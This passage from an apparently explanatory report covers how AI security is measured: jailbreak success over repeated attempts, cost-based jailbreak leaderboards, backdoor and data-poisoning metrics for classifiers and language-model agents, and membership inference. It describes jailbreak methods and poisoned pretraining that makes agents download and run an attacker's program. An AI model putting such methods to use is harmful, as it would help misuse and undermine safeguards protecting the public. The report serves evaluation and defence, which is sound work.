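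| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If testers tried each request once, they would see about one success on each model and could not tell the two apart. But an attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything out of A and only one answer out of B, and B's developers can probably fix that failure once they know about it.

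The success rates in system cards have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's figure of 0.21% for prompt injections against GPT-6 Astra is an average over queries. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed in about 88% of scenarios. If attacks always succeeded in 0.21% of scenarios and never in the rest, making 1,000 attempts in each scenario would still succeed in only 0.21% of them.

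### Scores from different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that went wrong in this way. Huang and colleagues compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control token selection. It collects eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selects the most promising of the 392 for the judge to assess. For GCG, Huang and colleagues collected one response per request, using the text it had produced after 500 optimisation steps.

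If a model complies with a request once in 100 tries, it has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. A fairer test would also have judged 392 responses for GCG, for instance one response to each of 392 texts from its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request at each setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 score rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. If a request's chance of success per response rises from zero to 3%, the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeds rises from zero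 to 78%.

Resending a request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. In their large comparison, Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak had scored 88% under a similar judge, and many had stayed below 60%. Harmless prompts in the test set inflate both the 83% and the jailbreaks' scores. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should therefore show that it beats resending the request the same number of times.

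### Successes that do not repeat

ASR@N is a suitable measure when the attacker needs only one answer. Somebody who wants to sell a jailbreak, or build a product on it, needs it to work nearly every time. If a prompt works with probability $p$, it works in all of $k$ independent tries with probability $p^k$. Over ten tries, a prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

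Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested a stricter standard of this kind on four published attacks and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned a harmful verdict $k$ times in a row. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. The success rate of PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate did not change.

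The drop came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, though they present it as evidence that many jailbreaks succeed by luck. It disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that the judge gave the same response the same verdict each time, and it was much larger at the highest judge temperature. Crescendo, an attack that works up to the harmful request over several turns, had a ten-verdict score of 86% with the judge's temperature at zero and 32% with it at one. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the discussion of results mentions a test set of ten prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000.

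A harmful answer is a real failure even if the model gives it only once in 50 tries. But ASR@N also counts false alarms from the judge, and every extra attempt adds another chance of one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, a model that always refuses will have an ASR@100 of about 63%, the same as model A. The more attempts a test allows, the more important it is for people to read the responses counted as successes.

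Setting the target model's temperature to zero does not reliably stop an attacker from getting new answers by repeating a prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Predicting many attempts from few

Few testers can make 1,000 attempts on every request. Estimating ASR@N by putting each request's observed success rate from 100 attempts into the formula can underestimate the risk from requests that never succeeded, because it sets their success probability to zero. If the true probability is one in 500, the request has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

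Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better method, called SABER. It assumes that the probabilities $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The tester counts the successes for each request and fits α and β to the counts. A request with probability $\theta$ holds out through $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that hold out:

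$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The factor in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ is the same for any number of attempts, so it cancels when the tester divides the expression for $N$ attempts by the one for the $n$ attempts already made. This leaves

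$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and the fitted α is 0.3. After 100 attempts per request, the attack has failed on 60% of requests. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by $0.1^{0.3}$, or about one half. After 1,000 attempts the attack has failed on about 30% of requests, so ASR@1000 is about 70%. After 10,000 it has failed on about 15%, so ASR is about 85%.

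The value of α reflects the requests that are hardest to break. If it is small, many requests have a probability close to zero and extra attempts help slowly. With α at 0.1 instead of 0.3, ASR@1000 in the example would be only 52%, and with α at 1 it would be 94%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

The test of SABER used 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious shortcut. Its worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. SABER's errors are more often underestimates, which are the worse kind in a safety test because they make a model look safer than it is.

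The experiment also showed that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better on the first attempt than a program that randomly scrambles letters. By the fifteenth attempt the scrambling program was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffix-writing model.

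SABER depends on two assumptions that may fail. The first is the Beta distribution, which passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. It gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR climbs towards 100% as attempts increase, which would be badly wrong for model B. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some requests never succeed, so the predicted ASR levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

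The method also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as Google DeepMind's teams of agents did, should do better than the curve predicts. Attackers will do worse if the provider closes their account after 50 suspicious requests.

A tester with a fixed number of attempts usually gets a more precise estimate by spreading them across many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from 1,000 requests with ten attempts each. Testers with only 159 requests should use all of them before adding attempts per request.

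#### Budget@τ

The formula also works backwards. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts per request at which ASR reaches a chosen level τ:

$$N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the example, Budget@90% is $100 \times 6^{1/0.3}$, or about 39,000 attempts. This estimate is very sensitive to α. It would be about 17,000 if α were 0.35 and about 130,000 if α were 0.25, so a tester should report a range.

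Feng and colleagues checked three predictions of Budget@95%, each made from 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Those are good results, but none required extrapolating much beyond twice the number of attempts already made. The 39,000 in the example is nearly 400 times the number measured.

### Queries, computation and expert hours

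A count of attempts doesn't reflect how much effort each one takes. One step of GCG runs the model more than a hundred times, while pasting a request into a ready-made template takes almost no computation. Testers have tried several other units for measuring effort.

Queries to the target matter mainly because the provider can see them. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every call gives the provider another opportunity to notice the attack and intervene. They therefore give a successful attack a score of

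$$1-0.2\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of calls after the first and $m$ is the maximum allowed. Failed attacks score zero. On Zephyr, a small open model, this lowered PAIR's result from 60% to 48%, while an attack that uses a single persuasive message stayed at 61%.

PAIR's penalty comes from the test setup. The attack used all 20 allowed calls every time, even if an earlier one might have been enough, so its discounted scores on all three models are exactly 80% of the originals. The weight of 0.2 is also arbitrary. GCG needs the model's parameters, so its user can search on a private copy that no provider monitors. It would be simpler to publish the success rate along with the typical number of calls the provider could have seen.

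Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Running a model with $P$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2PL$ of them. The researchers ran three attacks on ten small open models, for up to ten steps per request, and recorded the average computation an attacker had spent by the time half the requests had given way. These are the results for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model:

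| Attack | Success within ten steps, 0.5B model | Success within ten steps, 7B model | Trillion operations to reach 50%, 0.5B | Trillion operations to reach 50%, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |

The larger model took 20 times as much computation to break as the smaller one when attacked with GCG, but less than three times as much when attacked with templates. A sensible attacker would use templates, so someone who tested only with GCG would overestimate how much safer size had made the model.

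Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size rather than its safety. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of GCG takes about 15 times as much compute whether the model resists or not. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. The absolute totals also need some caution because, by the paper's formula, a single call to its judge should take about 30 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table.

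Computation is more useful for comparing attacks on the same model. On Qwen3-4B, templates succeeded on 86% of requests within ten steps, and on a version with extra safety training they succeeded on 83%. The computation needed to reach 50% success rose slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, possibly because the safety training had used only attacks in ordinary language. The computation needed to attack the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between topics, with cybercrime requiring much less than harassment.

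An attacker can also do the computationally heavy part of the work on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG texts on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The texts worked on only 15% of requests, and more computation did not help, but the attacker needed only enough computation to optimise them on the small model.

None of these units includes the time of a skilled person who knows what to try. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this in expert hours. Expert hours are easy to understand but hard to compare, because ten hours by somebody who has broken the previous three versions of a model may achieve more than 100 hours by a newcomer. If five people each spend 40 hours and find nothing, the result is only "more than 200 hours", since the next attempt might succeed at hour 201 or never. The hours also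 cover only discovery. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person can copy it in a few minutes.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The research organisation FAR.AI has priced jailbreaks of commercial models in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came out. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models.

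The leaderboard tests for universal jailbreaks. A single jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in at least one of five fields of misuse: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each field has 72 requests. Half are technical requests that have little legitimate use however the user words them, and half openly state a harmful purpose.

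The team started with 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, claims of authority and text encodings, most of them adapted from public sources. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible jailbreaks, so the team tested one sample of 1,000 random combinations and another of 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. To save money, the testers first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests, and used the full 72 only for those that worked on at least half.

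| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. Newer models were not always safer. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

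The expert's sample shows how much skill can reduce an attacker's fees. About 77% of the hand-made combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Someone with that red-teamer's experience would need only one or two tries on Grok and about two on Gemini, so they would pay far less than $58 or $278 in fees, though the leaderboard does not put a price on that experience.

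#### How the dollar figure works

The estimate assumes an attacker who picks combinations at random and tests them economically. He tries each on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half work, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. That number is large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of missing the stronger. He stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is then approximately

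$$\text{cost} = c\,\big[8 + s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot r.$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that survive the first test, $V$ is the number of combinations in the sample, and $W$ is the number of those expected to pass both tests. The factor $r$, which is at least 1, raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because similar combinations are harder to find by chance than the same number of different ones.

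Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 200 of 1,000 combinations survive the first test, 40 should pass both tests, and $r$ is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 27 attempts per combination and goes through 25 combinations, or the equivalent of 37.5 after correcting by $r$. The attack costs about $51.

The estimated price depends heavily on the attacker's method. For chemical weapons on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $307 with the first test and about $3,300 without it. When Timm and colleagues varied these and other settings, the dollar figures changed a lot, but the order of the models never did.

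If no combination works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set $W$ to 3, the highest expected number of successes still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. This gives "more than $14,200" per field for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The random search gives the same figure for biological weapons on the other two models.

That lower bound is easy to overrate, because finding no successes in the random sample is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks made from the same building blocks. Three expected successes in 1,000 is a rate of 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The bound also applies only to random search, and a cleverer attacker might need much less effort.

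The figures for Grok and Gemini could be too low because they cover only the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which would take time to build. They could also be too high because the automated judges missed some successes. In a sample that people labelled, the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get an observed success rate of 75%, so the count probably leaves out some effective jailbreaks. The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

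#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types reliably produces practical help in the five fields. A model that passes may still be insecure, but Timm and colleagues say that failing proves a lack of up-to-date security, since other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks.

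The main reason is that the standard leaves out every attack that adapts to its target. It allows a fixed follow-up message, but not a search that changes the prompt based on the model's responses. FAR.AI excluded such searches because running them for every request on every model would cost too much. It acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak in July 2026, but it doesn't show which of the two passing models is more robust or how long a determined attacker would need.

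### Whether a high price is a defence

Researchers disagree about whether robustness tests should account for the cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues asked only whether a defence would hold against a well-resourced attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this leaves out what matters in practice, because real attackers have budgets and look for a return. Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and accept that an attacker with unlimited resources could succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore suggest that a defence could protect a model by making attacks expensive, as well as by making them fail.

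Some developers have begun to report the attacker's effort as a separate result. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. They report that this cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5% and raised the effort an attacker needs for each success.

Comparing language models with ciphers makes the models look more secure than they are. Confidence in a good cipher rests on decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut, whereas the measured effort of a jailbreak reflects only the easiest method tried so far. Like measured robust accuracy, that figure is an upper bound on the true value. Testing with strong, adaptive attackers therefore has to come first, and Nasr and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

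Once the attacks are strong, price provides information that a success rate does not, especially if the attacker has to pay again for every answer. Suppose a spammer wants 10,000 different messages from model A, which complies once in 100 tries, and each try costs one cent. Each message costs him about a dollar, so if he earns ten cents from each, he will give up. But if he can find a universal jailbreak for $278, finding it costs him less than three cents a message. He can also share it with others. Even a jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find comes to $14.20 each when split among 1,000 people, and a group planning a serious attack might readily pay the whole sum.

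The relevant price of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can switch to another model. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help. For misuse, the relevant price is therefore that of the sufficiently capable model that is cheapest to break. A developer who makes jailbreaks expensive only partly protects the public while a competitor's model costs $58 to break. But a thief who wants a contract from a particular mailbox has to pay whatever it costs to get past the assistant that guards it.

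## Measuring attacks on training data and on secrets

Robust accuracy measures what an attacker can achieve by altering the input to a finished model. It can miss tampering with the training data, and it does not measure leaks at all. Suppose someone labels photographs of stop signs with a small white square in one corner as "speed limit" and adds them to a classifier's training set. The finished classifier may read ordinary stop signs correctly and withstand every change of up to three grey levels per pixel. Painting a white square on a dark sign takes a far larger change, so a test within that limit would not include it. A medical classifier could diagnose every patient correctly and still reveal whose records its developers used to train it.

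### Success with the trigger, accuracy without it

A backdoor test gives two numbers. Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and let $y_t$ be the target class, meaning the label the attacker wants. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines the numbers as

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

This version of the ASR leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show speed-limit signs. A perfect classifier without a backdoor would label those 100 "speed limit" whether or not they had a white square, so counting all 1,000 images would give it an ASR of 10%.

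A clean model can have an ASR above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this baseline by training models on correct labels and adding the trigger to test images. These models labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be no evidence of a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, but strong evidence of one that turns trucks into deer.

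Some researchers add a third number, the rate at which nearly correct triggers activate the backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) called it the attack success rate with a wrong key, and an effective attack should keep it at zero. A backdoor that responds to many similar patterns is more likely to go off by accident, which could expose it.

A defence needs both a low ASR and a high clean accuracy, since it could remove any backdoor by wrecking the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. In the paper's own experiments on ImageNet, several defences reduced clean accuracy to near zero. Only one, Metasift, worked at that scale, with an ASR of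 at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On the smaller CIFAR-100 set, Metasift also lowered the ASR of an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, but clean accuracy fell below 10%.

Easy tests make a defence look better than it is. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Testing only against difficult attacks can also hide weaknesses, since a very simple attack still had an ASR of 93.8% against one defence.

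Overall clean accuracy can hide serious damage to a single class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 model with an ASR of 0.05% and a clean accuracy 0.72 percentage points higher than before the repair, but its worst-affected class had lost 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can offset. A repair that causes such a loss in an important class, such as stop signs, may do more harm than the backdoor.

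A low ASR after a repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because the tester usually tries only the original trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested three defences on traffic signs against an attacker who re-optimises the trigger after the repair. For the paper's own defence, the new ASR stayed below 50% in only half of the scenarios. Some of the attacker's successes may be ordinary adversarial examples, since the attacker computed a separate change for each image. A tester could find out how many by running the same search on a model that never had a backdoor.

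All these measurements require knowing the trigger, which researchers normally do because they planted it themselves. They are useful for comparing defences, but a company that downloads a model from a stranger can't calculate the model's ASR without guessing the trigger.

### The cost in poisoned examples

Researchers have usually stated how much poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, most often 1% or 5% in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. For language models, whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned documents matters a great deal, because developers train larger models on more data. If an attack needs a fixed share, a model with 20 times as much data takes 20 times as many poisoned documents. If it needs a fixed number, the extra data gives no protection.

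Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated every combination three times.

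The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of the model's text (how unpredictable its tokens are) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

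The result covers a narrow kind of harm. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't let an attacker steal anything. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it before any fine-tuning. They found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They tested switching from English to German by continuing to train an existing model, and they planted compliance with harmful requests during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

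Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor with a much more dangerous behaviour survives post-training. They write that the backdoors in the 2025 study did survive it, but the 2025 paper states that this was not assessed. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts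 and reported ASR@32.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Trigger | ASR@32, 4-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | An ordinary-looking file path in the user's request | 92.7% |
| 0.1% | A rare string planted in text the agent reads | 10.5% |
| 0.01% (one run) | The rare string | 0.8% |
| 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents (one run) | The rare string | 1.4% |

Backdoors can therefore survive clean post-training, but 250 documents are not always enough to plant one. With ten times as many, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even though the agent got 32 tries at each. Its success rate per try could be as low as 0.04%. A share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million documents. The bottom two rows are also noisy, since the smaller dose appears to work better. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at the lower doses, so their work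 does not show how few documents it would need.

With the file-path trigger at 0.1%, ASR@32 rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three models had the same amount of training data, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable, but not whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one.

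A failed poisoning attack is weak evidence that the dose was too small, because the poison itself may have been poor. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two ways. At the same dose of 0.1%, one gave the 92.7% in the table and the other gave 3.2%. A developer who had tried only the second would have concluded that the training process was nearly safe. Results from one model also may not hold for another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that a backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger ones.

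The number of examples is also only a proxy for the attacker's cost, which depends on how hard it is to get them into the data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, would cost around $60, or less than a cent for each of the 40,000 images. Getting 250 examples into a company's private fine-tuning data could cost far more, because the attacker might have to bribe a contractor.

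#### Damage without a trigger

An attacker who wants to ruin a model for everybody needs no trigger, so the measure is the loss of ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compare the perplexity of a poisoned model on clean text with that of a clean model trained in the same way:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

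Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, not a perturbation limit, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that the researchers fit to their results. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, but their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers. For a developer who filters the data, removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage to a hundredth if $a$ is 2, but only to about a sixteenth if $a$ is 1.2.

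Both constants changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a developer can't simply apply a curve from a small model to a large one. A developer relying on average perplexity would also miss a model that has become much worse on one subject but stayed the same on the rest.

### Rounds until honest participants are corrupted

In peer-to-peer training, several participants train copies of a model on their own data and exchange updates without a central server. Hospitals might do this to avoid sharing patients' records. A dishonest participant can send updates that contain a backdoor, which honest participants add to their own models and pass on.

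The 2021 NATO survey of robustness gives a measure for this setting: the number of training rounds until the honest participants are corrupted. More rounds mean a more robust system. The measure comes from *Investigating the robustness of peer-to-peer machine learning* by Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019), who studied such attacks with military coalitions in mind. If the participants stop after 25 rounds, they finish before an attack that takes 40 rounds can corrupt them, but they would need to detect one that takes five rounds almost at once.

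The number of rounds depends on what counts as corrupted. Suppose the backdoor's ASR on an honest participant's model is 20% after five rounds, 60% after ten and 95% after thirty. A threshold of 50% gives at most ten rounds, while a threshold of 90% gives up to thirty, so a defender could make the system look better by choosing the higher threshold. The number also depends on whether counting stops when the first honest participant's model is corrupted or when the last one is. If a test ends after 50 rounds without corruption, the result is only "more than 50".

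More recent studies measure how far the backdoor spreads. Northeastern University's *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* reports that attackers controlling 5% of the participants achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 42%, while accuracy on clean data fell by no more than two percentage points. Attackers could raise the ASR further by crashing a few other participants' computers.

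Averaging ASR over participants can hide a participant that the attacker controls completely. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore also reports the highest ASR that any honest participant reached in any round. With the paper's own defence, CHORUS, this maximum never exceeded 10%. A rival defence, AlignIns, did equally well in two runs of the main experiment but left one participant fully backdoored in the third. A tester who did only one run would probably have missed this failure.

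### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. To measure exposure to this attack, a tester trains a model on half of a data set and holds out the other half. The attacker receives records from both halves and guesses which ones the model trained on.

In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that records with a low model error were members, because training reduces the error on the training examples. Researchers used to score such attacks by accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so blind guessing scores 50%.

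Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. With test A, the attacker identifies ten members with no false alarms and makes no claim about anyone else. With test B, the attacker classifies everyone and is right 55% of the time.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members named | 10 | 550 |
| Non-members wrongly named | 0 | 450 |
| Accuracy, counting everyone not named as a guess of "non-member" | 50.5% | 55% |
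| Share of named people who are members | 100% | 55% |

B has the higher accuracy, but A is the more serious breach of privacy. If the data come from an HIV clinic, A has exposed ten patients, whereas B's guesses about any one person are hardly better than chance.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use a similar comparison to argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. They recommend the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly identified as members), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. In the example, test A has a true-positive rate of 1% with no false positives.

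They show the problem on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The simple attack based on error was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attacker should be most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. It was much better at recognising non-members, and was always right among the 1% of images with the highest error.

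The simple attack fails because some records are easy. A model may have a low error on a clear photograph of a truck even if it has never seen that photograph. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains several substitute models, some with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the errors in each group. The attacker then compares how likely the target model's error $\ell$ is under the two curves:

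$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})}.$$

Suppose the error on a strange photograph is around 0.3 for models that trained on it and around 2.5 for the others. If the target's error is 0.4, the photograph was almost certainly in its training data. For the clear photograph of a truck, both groups might have errors around 0.1, so the attacker can't tell whether the target trained on it and makes no claim. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks did.

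Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate has become standard. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports this rate and adds a score that averages over the range of low false-positive rates, so the result depends less on a single threshold.

A weak attack makes a model look private, even when the measure is well chosen. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) tested four attacks, and only LiRA and one other recent attack succeeded at low false-positive rates. A developer who used either of the other two could report a true-positive rate near zero for a model that leaks.

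A small test can mislead in the other direction. If an attacker raises no false alarms among 1,000 non-members, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the attacker then applies test A to a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the data. At a rate of 0.3%, the test would wrongly name about 300 people alongside the ten real members it identifies. A tester measuring a false-positive rate of 0.001% needs at least 100,000 non-members to expect one false alarm.

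### Extracting training data

The basic measure of extraction is how much training data, such as private letters, the attacker correctly recovers, but the number of wrong candidates also matters.

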